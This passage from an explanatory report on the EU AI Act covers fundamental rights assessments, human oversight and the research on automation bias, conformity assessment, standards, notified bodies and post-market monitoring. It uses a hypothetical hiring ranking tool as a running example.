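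The Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments on 16 November 2026. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a draft notice explaining who must do an assessment and when. The consultation runs until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is looking for deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version from 2 December 2027.

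Deployers covered by Article 27 must send the market surveillance authority a completed questionnaire on the system's impact on fundamental rights. This is one of the few detailed documents about a high-risk system that an authority receives without asking. But Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve it or even reply, and deployers don't have to wait for a response before using the system.

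A questionnaire can prompt people to consider more risks, but they still have to weigh them. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right. The method uses no numerical scores and never averages across rights, so a bank that adopted it couldn't offset a serious risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy.

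### How companies assess these risks in practice

The best evidence so far comes from the FRA report. Researchers carried out 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered systems for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. None of the providers and deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks.

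Many had at least thought about discrimination, more than in a similar FRA study from 2020. Those working in the field of employment seemed to have the most experience reducing it. One recruitment expert tried to predict applicants' gender from the rest of their data. If the prediction worked, the data still contained *proxies*, seemingly neutral details that reveal a protected characteristic. One deployer replaced home addresses, which can reveal social class, with the distance to work.

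Other rights got much less attention. Nobody interviewed about employment mentioned the right to engage in work, and nobody in education mentioned the right to education. Companies often couldn't say why they had chosen a particular safeguard or whether it worked. Many relied heavily on a human checking the output. One deployer of a hiring system had measured gender and age bias, but the results led to no new measures or policies.

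The interviews suggest that many companies will start with little experience of the judgements that Articles 9 and 27 require. Some interviewees knew this. One provider in employment said, "No system is unbiased. What is acceptable and how to measure it?" Several also expected the Act to help them, because it would force careless competitors to do the same work. The interviews don't show how many companies will break the rules in 2027, since the sample of 38 is small and they took place before the duties applied and before most of the guidance existed.

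### Recognising compliance on paper

A company can produce every document on time without making its system safer. The software firm might write that it "tested the tool for bias and found the results acceptable", which could be true of both the 9% and the 13% version. An official who asked for the file would need to look for details that are hard to supply without doing the work.

The dates in the file are a good first check. The firm must define its metrics before testing, so a 55% threshold first recorded the day after a test result of 60% is suspicious. The test data should resemble the retailer's applicants, and the file should include results from before and after each safeguard was added. The file probably describes a procedure that nobody uses if it has never led to a change in the product, stays the same through several new versions of the product, or lists risks that would fit any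 other product equally well.

Even a real test can miss bias. One deployer told FRA about a system that assesses prisoners on measures such as their risk of reoffending or violence. Two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system used. But an expert told FRA that the system appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. Both statements could be true if ethnicity wasn't one of the variables. An official reading such an audit should therefore ask which groups the auditors compared, and whether they had the data to compare them.

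## Human oversight by the people who use a system

Many of the companies that FRA interviewed relied on a person to catch their system's mistakes. The Act makes this compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs, and Article 26 requires the deployer to supply those people. No public official takes part in this oversight. Experiments suggest that human overseers miss many errors and add some of their own.

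### What the provider must build in

Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act shows no change to this article in 2026.

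As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the person overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

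In the ranking tool, the software firm might show recruiters why an applicant scored badly and let them move that applicant up the list or turn the scores off. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks Article 14 down into questions that a developer can check, such as whether recruiters can adjust rankings outside a few predefined exceptional cases, and whether the tool suspends itself when its uncertainty passes a set threshold.

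Article 14 requires effective human oversight, which a recruiter who approves every list without reading it doesn't provide. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing and so mainly concerns whether a human took part. The AI Act doesn't define how many errors an overseer must catch for oversight to count as effective. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a psychology paper, points to the same gap and adds that the Act doesn't specify what skills overseers need.

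### Two people for a biometric match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means matching people against a database, usually from a distance and without their active involvement. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a photo on a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

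The word "separately" matters. If each person confirms 30% of false matches and they judge independently, both will confirm only 9% of them. If the second person sees the first one's answer and tends to agree, the figure could be close to 30%.

The rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A member state can therefore remove the second check in areas where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim.

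### What the deployer must arrange

The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Otherwise it is free to organise its staff as it chooses. The Act sets no minimum hours of training and no maximum number of cases per person. The retailer could choose an experienced recruiter who has an hour for each vacancy, or a shop manager who has read a short guide and has five minutes for each.

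People can also be discouraged from using the authority they have on paper. If recruiters must justify every override to their manager but never have to justify accepting a score, most will learn to accept the scores. Monitoring can also wear people down. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that long periods of it can be monotonous and stressful, and can take experts away from the core of their expertise.

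### Experiments with hiring and lending decisions

The European Commission's research body, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the largest tests of human oversight. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

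The researchers divided the professionals into three groups of similar size. One group decided alone. Another received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third received advice from an AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those using the discriminatory AI favoured men. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but bias by nationality did not.

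Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI. Their preferences for certain kinds of applicant influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

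Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. They gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the AI recommended only one racial group for high-status jobs, about 90% of their selections favoured that group. The advice influenced even many participants who thought it was poor.

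These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the 55% is a share of individual choices and the 90% is a share of shortlists in which the favoured group had the majority. Wilson and colleagues also made the main candidates equally good, so participants could use the AI's advice to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate. The Joint Research Centre's applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, which gave the professionals other reasons to choose. Both experiments simulated hiring with low stakes, so neither shows exactly what a recruiter would do at work.

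The best evidence in favour of human review comes from real recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. It divided women's chance of selection by men's, a ratio that was 60% in the first test of the ranking tool. The ratio was 70% for the AI's top recommendations, 81% for recruiters who searched without the AI, and 85% for recruiters who looked at the AI's list and then searched for more candidates themselves.

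Part of the improvement came from reviewing the list. The ratio was 79% among the AI-recommended candidates whom recruiters contacted, so the recruiters had removed some of the AI's bias. The ratio was best, at 88%, among the candidates they found afterwards in their own searches. A recruiter at the retailer who sees only the tool's top 50 has no such chance to find the people it missed.

The Jobindex study was not a randomised experiment. Recruiters decided for themselves when to look at the recommendations, so the two sets of jobs may have differed in other ways. Jobindex also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which many employers don't do.

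### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Reviewers find some errors much more easily than others. In Beck, Eckman and colleagues' *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure.

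This is a problem for Article 14, which relies on people especially for risks the provider couldn't remove. If engineers have already fixed the obvious faults, the remaining errors may well be the kind people are worst at spotting.

Experts are less likely than novices to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

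People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. Automation bias occurred in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Participants in both groups were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Warning people to trust the machine less could therefore lead them to accept less incorrect advice but reject more correct advice.

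### Whether oversight rules can do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies can do harm by making flawed tools look legitimate, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human in charge. When a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can also blame a front-line worker who had little chance of preventing it.

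Green would replace human oversight with *institutional oversight* as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a law that relied on oversight alone, because the Act also requires testing and safer design. But the Act doesn't include Green's main safeguards. A city council doesn't have to show in its fundamental rights assessment that its oversight measures work, and it doesn't need approval for the assessment.

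The usual reply to Green is that oversight often fails because companies design it badly, and that they could design it better. There is some evidence for this. The psychology paper on AI error found that warning people about such errors reduced the bias they picked up from the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system, and points to research on making them think slowly and deliberately. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, taking a test of unconscious bias before choosing candidates shifted some choices by about 13 percentage points towards candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes, although the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

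Some plausible remedies don't work. Offering participants a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the study by Beck and colleagues, and participants flagged fewer errors when they were asked to supply the correct figure for each one. This matters for interface design, because many systems make accepting a result easier than changing it. Explanations have mixed effects. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit in simulated parole decisions. But in a randomised study of 457 clinicians, described in *From model failure to system harm*, biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations didn't significantly reduce that effect.

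The reply shows that oversight can be improved, but not that a particular deployer's oversight works. The most convincing part of Green's proposal is therefore the demand for evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for effective oversight but acknowledges that researchers don't yet fully understand the conditions for it. Even so, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to measure how well the overseers perform.

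### When reviewers add more errors than they remove

Suppose the retailer's recruiters review 10,000 of the tool's rankings, one per applicant, and 500 are wrong. The recruiters fix 30% of the wrong rankings, about the share of errors that Beck and colleagues' participants caught when spotting an error required understanding the rules. The recruiters also wrongly reverse 2% of the correct rankings.

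| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter accepted the ranking | 9,310 | 350 | 9,660 |
| Recruiter overrode the ranking | 190 | 150 | 340 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The recruiters correct 150 errors and create 190, so the number of errors rises from 500 to 540. They create more errors than they correct because the 2% rate of wrong reversals applies to 19 times as many rankings as the 30% rate of corrections.

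The same recruiters would be useful with a less accurate tool. If 1,000 of the rankings were wrong, they would fix 300 and introduce 180 new errors. At these rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the tool gets more than 6.25% of rankings wrong. If a provider improves its tool, a deployer's unchanged review process could therefore start adding more errors than it removes.

The count gives all errors equal weight, though some may be worse than others. If the recruiters saved 150 good applicants from rejection and invited 190 weaker ones to an interview, the retailer might reasonably think the review worthwhile. The review would look much worse if, in most of the 190 cases, the recruiters had instead moved qualified women down the list.

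### Records that would reveal the problem

Recruiters changed 340 rankings, or 3.4%, and 56% of those changes were mistakes. The retailer would need to know the right answers to learn that error rate. If it only counted overrides, the oversight would look healthy, because recruiters were clearly not approving everything.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for decisions that changed from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. The retailer could do the same by having recruiters judge some applications before they see the scores. For the other applications, it should record the tool's ranking, the recruiter's decision, the reason for any override and the time spent.

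The retailer could then ask other recruiters, who see neither the score nor the first decision, to judge all 340 overrides and a random sample of the accepted rankings. In a sample of 1,000 accepted rankings, they should find about 36 errors, which would suggest about 350 among all 9,660. Adding the 190 wrong overrides gives the total of 540 errors. Comparing the overrides for women and men would show whether the recruiters' changes favoured one sex. The second group will make mistakes too, so the retailer should have more than one person judge the difficult cases.

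The Act requires only some of these records. A high-risk system's logs must help the deployer monitor the system's operation, which arguably includes recording overrides, but Article 12 doesn't list overrides. The recruiter's final decision may be in the retailer's personnel software instead of the tool's log. The independent second judgements will exist only if the retailer chooses to pay for them. Without those judgements, an authority that obtained the logs might see 340 overrides but couldn't tell which were mistakes.

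## Showing conformity before a system is sold

Before selling the ranking tool, the software firm must put it through a conformity assessment under Article 43. For hiring tools, as for most uses on the high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, and no authority or outside assessor has to see the file.

### Who does the assessment

Under *internal control*, the provider carries out three checks set out in Annex VI of the Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. In this last check, the provider might find that the bias test on file used version 4 of the ranking tool, while it is about to sell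 version 5. The annex doesn't require whoever does the checks to be independent of the team that built the tool.

The alternative, in Annex VII, is assessment by a notified body, which examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It gets full access to the training and test data where necessary. It can demand more evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. If every other reasonable check is insufficient, it can also demand access to the trained model. It then issues a certificate or gives reasons for refusing one. A certificate for a listed use lasts up to four years. During that time the notified body audits the provider periodically and must assess any change that could affect compliance.

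| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed uses outside biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |

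The biometric heading covers remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people by their biometric data. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where there are none, *common specifications*, technical rules that the Commission writes. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must assess the system.

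The provider can normally choose any notified body. But if the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, and if the customer is an EU institution, the European Data Protection Supervisor does. A public authority would then have to approve the system before anyone used it, which is rare under the Act. The provider could still avoid this approval by applying the standards in full and choosing internal control.

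For AI in regulated products, the assessment under the product law also covers the AI Act's requirements. Where the product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option for a product containing high-risk AI. To use it, the manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The product law's procedure applies even if the system is also on the list of sensitive uses.

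The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses without a new law, though the European Parliament or the national governments could block the change. Under Article 43(6), the Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. The EU can therefore revise the rule fairly easily, but it would need evidence that self-assessment was failing, which would have to come mostly from inspections after sale.

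### Declaration, CE mark and registration

After the ranking tool passes the firm's checks, a manager signs the declaration of conformity. The declaration names the tool and the firm, lists any harmonised standards the firm used, and states that the tool complies with the Act and EU data protection law.

The firm then adds the CE mark. For a tool that customers use online, the mark can be digital if they can easily find it in the interface or through a machine-readable code. When a notified body is responsible for an assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The ranking tool's mark has no number, so a buyer can tell that no notified body certified it.

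Before the sale, the firm must also register itself and the tool in the EU database. The public will be able to see:

- the firm's name and contact details;
- the tool's name, intended purpose and status, such as whether it is still on the market;
- a short description of the data it uses and how it works;
- the countries where it is available;
- the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use.

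The entry doesn't include the technical documentation, the risk file or the bias tests. A rejected applicant could learn that the tool scores CVs against a job description, but not that it shortlisted 13% of women and 15% of men, unless the firm included those figures in the instructions. Nobody has to approve the entry before the firm can start selling.

The applicant also couldn't use the database to find out which shops use the tool, because private deployers don't have to register. A city council that used the tool to hire librarians would have to register, and its entry would include summaries of its fundamental rights assessment and any data protection assessment. The database covers only listed uses, so most AI in regulated products won't appear in it. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers, and certain police and migration systems go into a section of the database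 that the public can't see.

In 2026 the European Union shortened the registration entries for exempt systems, such as the firm's tool for reformatting CVs. The firm must still name the ground for exemption, but it no longer has to list the countries where it sells the tool or summarise its reasons, so officials can't tell from the entry why the firm thinks the tool is exempt. In the same law, the EU called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

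If the firm later makes a substantial modification to the ranking tool, it must repeat the conformity assessment. If the tool keeps learning after it is sold, changes that the firm planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The firm therefore doesn't need a new assessment every time the tool updates itself, but the quality of the original plan matters more.

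### What harmonised standards do

Harmonised standards are meant to turn vague words in the requirements, such as "appropriate", into steps an engineer can follow. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, are writing them for the AI Act. Their members are national standards organisations, which send experts to a joint committee on AI. The committee is working on ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI.

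A standard gains legal effect when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 then gives a provider that follows the standard a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but must then describe in detail how they met the requirements.

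The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 (*CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*) and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it. It is part of a broader set of standards still in development (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A standard on cybersecurity, for example, was still a draft in July.

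EN 18286 should help the software firm set up its procedures, but a quality management standard is unlikely to settle whether 13% against 15% is an acceptable result. Its legal effect is also slightly unclear. Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity for the requirements on AI systems in Articles 8 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. A paragraph that the EU added in 2026 refers to a presumption for both groups of articles, so the lawmakers probably meant to include that duty.

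Slow progress on standards also affects biometrics. If the high-risk rules applied today, a provider of an emotion recognition system would almost certainly have to use a notified body, because a single quality management standard doesn't cover the requirements for the system itself.

Under Article 42, authorities must also presume that a system meets the requirement to account for the setting where customers will use it if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflects that setting. The firm could benefit by training and testing the ranking tool on applications for shop jobs in the countries where the retailer hires. Certain cybersecurity certificates give a similar presumption for the Act's security requirements.

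### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission first requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, more than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. Longterm Wiki reports that in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026, including publishing some drafts straight after a successful public consultation and vote. EN 18286 was ready only three weeks before the original start date for listed uses.

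When the European Union postponed the rules, it explained that the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment systems, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Providers could legally have met Articles 8 to 15 without the standards, using their own methods. But each company would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and national authorities might have disagreed about it.

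The delay shows how much the high-risk rules depend on private committees, even though elected lawmakers wrote the requirements. The new start dates are fixed, so another late standard wouldn't postpone them automatically, but it would give companies the same argument for another delay.

### Should private bodies write these rules?

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that the real rule-making under the Act would arguably happen in standardisation. They doubted that standards bodies, which have little experience with fundamental rights, were suited to the task. A standard for testing a hiring tool for bias, for example, involves a political choice about which kinds of unequal treatment matter. Companies can pay experts to attend years of technical meetings, which charities and trade unions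 often can't afford to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the legal status of such standards in *James Elliott* (2016), a case in which an Irish builder had sued a supplier over stone that swelled and cracked a youth centre in Dublin. The Court held that a harmonised standard for such stone was part of EU law even though a private body had written it, because the Commission had requested it, supervised its development and published its reference. The Court could therefore interpret the standard, but it held that the presumption attached to it didn't decide whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract. By the same reasoning, following an AI standard probably wouldn't settle a dispute between the retailer and the software firm over whether the ranking tool was fit for use.

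If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them, but standards bodies usually charge for copies. Two non-profit groups asked the Commission for free access to four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused, citing copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards.

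The same reasoning should apply to EN 18286, now that the Commission has published a reference to it. It helps less with drafts, which people need to read while they can still change them. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026), a web page for the draft cybersecurity standard, offers the full text for sale.

Defenders of the system reply that standards are voluntary and draw on expertise the Commission lacks, and that the Commission checks each one before giving it legal effect. The Commission can also write common specifications if standards are late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights, provided no suitable standard is expected soon. Outside groups also take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

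The Commission's powers are a good answer to the criticism that private bodies have the final say. The claim that standards are voluntary is a weaker answer, particularly for biometrics, where a provider that rejects the standards loses the right to assess itself. The Commission's powers also do not ensure that the public can follow how a committee reached its decisions. The European Ombudswoman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions, raised this problem with the Commission in November, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

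### Who can act as a notified body

A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It can't design or market high-risk AI, or do consulting work that would compromise its judgement. A national *notifying authority* assesses candidates, designates those that qualify and monitors them. The Commission and other member states can object to a designation, and the Commission can withdraw one if the member state fails to act. Public authorities supervise notified bodies more closely than they do most of the systems.

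The Act also makes it harder for a provider to shop around for a lenient assessor. A provider must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about the certificates they refuse. They must also report approvals and refusals to the notifying authority, so the authority learns about these systems without having to ask.

The Commission must publish a list of the bodies designated under the Act. The list is probably still short, because many countries were slow to set up the necessary procedures and the codes that define what each body may assess entered the law only in July 2026. The codes cover types of products and biometric systems, and technologies such as image processing, generative AI and AI agents.

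Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can temporarily assess the AI in them too, if they meet conditions on independence and expertise. This permission lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for a full designation by 28 January 2028. But the requirements for AI in products begin in August 2028, about six months after the temporary permission ends. If notifying authorities process the applications slowly, manufacturers may struggle to find an assessor when they need one.

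### Assessments under the AI Office

The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment needed by a high-risk system it supervises (Article 75(1e)). The Office now supervises many systems that run on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or by another company in its group. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

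Suppose a company uses its own language model to build an emotion recognition system for market research, and the company doesn't qualify for self-assessment. It applies to the Commission, which must assign the assessment to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can withdraw the assignment immediately if the work is inadequate. The company pays the notified body directly.

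This is closer to government approval than an ordinary notified body's certificate is, because a public authority is responsible for the assessment. The Commission also appears to choose the assessor, which would remove one reason for notified bodies to please providers. But the change affects few systems. The ranking tool would still need only internal control, even if the software firm had built it on its own general-purpose model. National authorities mostly remain responsible for AI in regulated products, so Article 75(1e) will mainly matter for biometrics.

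### What the breast implant scandal shows about notified bodies

The best-known failure involving a notified body concerned Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared. French authorities established the fraud in 2010. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. The German certification firm TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for PIP's quality system. In *Schmitt* (2017), a case brought by a German patient, the Court of Justice noted that TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It had never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

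The Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. After the scandal, the EU changed its medical device law to require notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't say that any must be unannounced. The stricter rule still applies to AI in medical devices.

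The comparison is useful because assessment under Annex VII also concentrates on the provider's documents and quality system, and the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. A dishonest provider could show the notified body one version of its model and sell another, which would be easier than replacing silicone. But a notified body assessing an AI system has an express right of access to the training data and, if necessary, the model, and it must run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

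PIP was also a deliberate fraud, and a single case can't show how often notified bodies fail. The case doesn't support internal control either, because an outside assessor that misses a fraud may still catch honest mistakes, and a company that lies to an assessor could just as easily sign a false declaration about its own product.

### What happened with New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit must compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. These requirements are stricter than those of the AI Act, which requires neither an outside audit of the ranking tool nor a public table of its selection rates.

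For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, less than 5%, and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they couldn't tell from the outside whether an employer without a report was breaking the law or the law didn't apply to it. Some employers may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that their tools didn't influence decisions enough to be covered, a judgement the law leaves to employers.

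The AI Act has a similar weakness, because a provider that wrongly decides its tool has no listed use will not register it in the EU database. But officials can at least check the entries of providers that claim the exemption for minor tasks, in one database instead of across hundreds of company websites.

The incentives differ too. New York put the duty on employers, with fines of at most $1,500 per violation, while the AI Act puts most duties on providers and sets much higher maximum fines. A software firm that sells one tool to many employers has more to lose than a single employer in New York, and its customers may ask for proof of compliance. The New York study therefore doesn't show how many providers will register under the AI Act, but it does suggest that officials shouldn't treat a missing entry as evidence that a company has no high-risk system.

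## Inspecting and correcting systems on the market

Once the ranking tool is on sale, a market surveillance authority can inspect it without waiting for a complaint. It can demand the test results that nobody outside the software firm has read, and order the firm to correct the tool or take it off the market. This gives the state far more power after the sale than before it. But the duties for hiring tools don't apply until 2 December 2027, so authorities haven't enforced them yet. Many member states have also been slow to decide which authority will enforce them.

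### The provider's own monitoring

After a high-risk system is sold, its provider makes the first checks. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as customers use it. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the requirements and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The provider must plan this monitoring before the sale, because the plan is part of the technical documentation.

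The ranking tool passed its last test by shortlisting 13% of women and 15% of men. Suppose the retailer then rewrites its job description to ask for "uninterrupted retail experience". Over the next three months, the tool ranks 4,000 applicants, half of them women, and shortlists 160 women (8%) and 280 men (14%). A woman is now 57% as likely as a man to be shortlisted, which is worse than before the firm corrected the tool. A firm that compares these rates every month will notice the change, but one that only tracks crashes and customer complaints probably won't, since the recruiters may be happy with their lists.

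The retailer knows who applied, but the firm does not. Deployers such as the retailer must pass relevant information to the provider, but Article 72 doesn't specify which figures they must provide, so the firm would be wise to list them in its contract. Providers of police systems may learn even less, because law enforcement authorities don't have to share sensitive operational data with them.

The Commission was originally supposed to write a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The European Union said the change would let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. It will also make it harder for officials to compare providers' plans.

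### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents* to the authority in the country where they happened. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider (or in some cases the deployer) becomes aware of the incident.

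| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A *widespread infringement*, broadly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| A breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

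A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule matters for software updated weekly, because a well-meant fix could destroy the evidence.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and must tell the Commission about the incident whether or not it has acted. Seven days is hardly enough to find out why a model ranks women lower, so the first measures will probably be temporary.

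Discrimination by a hiring tool is harder to recognise than a death or a power cut, and the firm has nothing to report until it decides that the gap of 8% against 14% probably breaks equality law. It could argue that the gap comes from the retailer's job description, or that fewer women had the required experience. It has an obvious reason to favour such explanations, since they spare it from reporting. Authorities will therefore probably learn more from incident reports about physical accidents than about unfair treatment, although most of the uses on the high-risk list mainly threaten people's rights.

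Article 73 requires only breaches of fundamental rights to be reported by makers of medical devices and by providers of listed systems that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

### Complaints from the public

Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The complainant can be an organisation, such as a trade union, and doesn't have to be a victim. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. People can already complain about breaches of the Act's bans and transparency duties.

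The authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. Article 85 doesn't set a deadline or entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation. An applicant who wants compensation from the retailer still has to rely on equality law or another law that provides for it.

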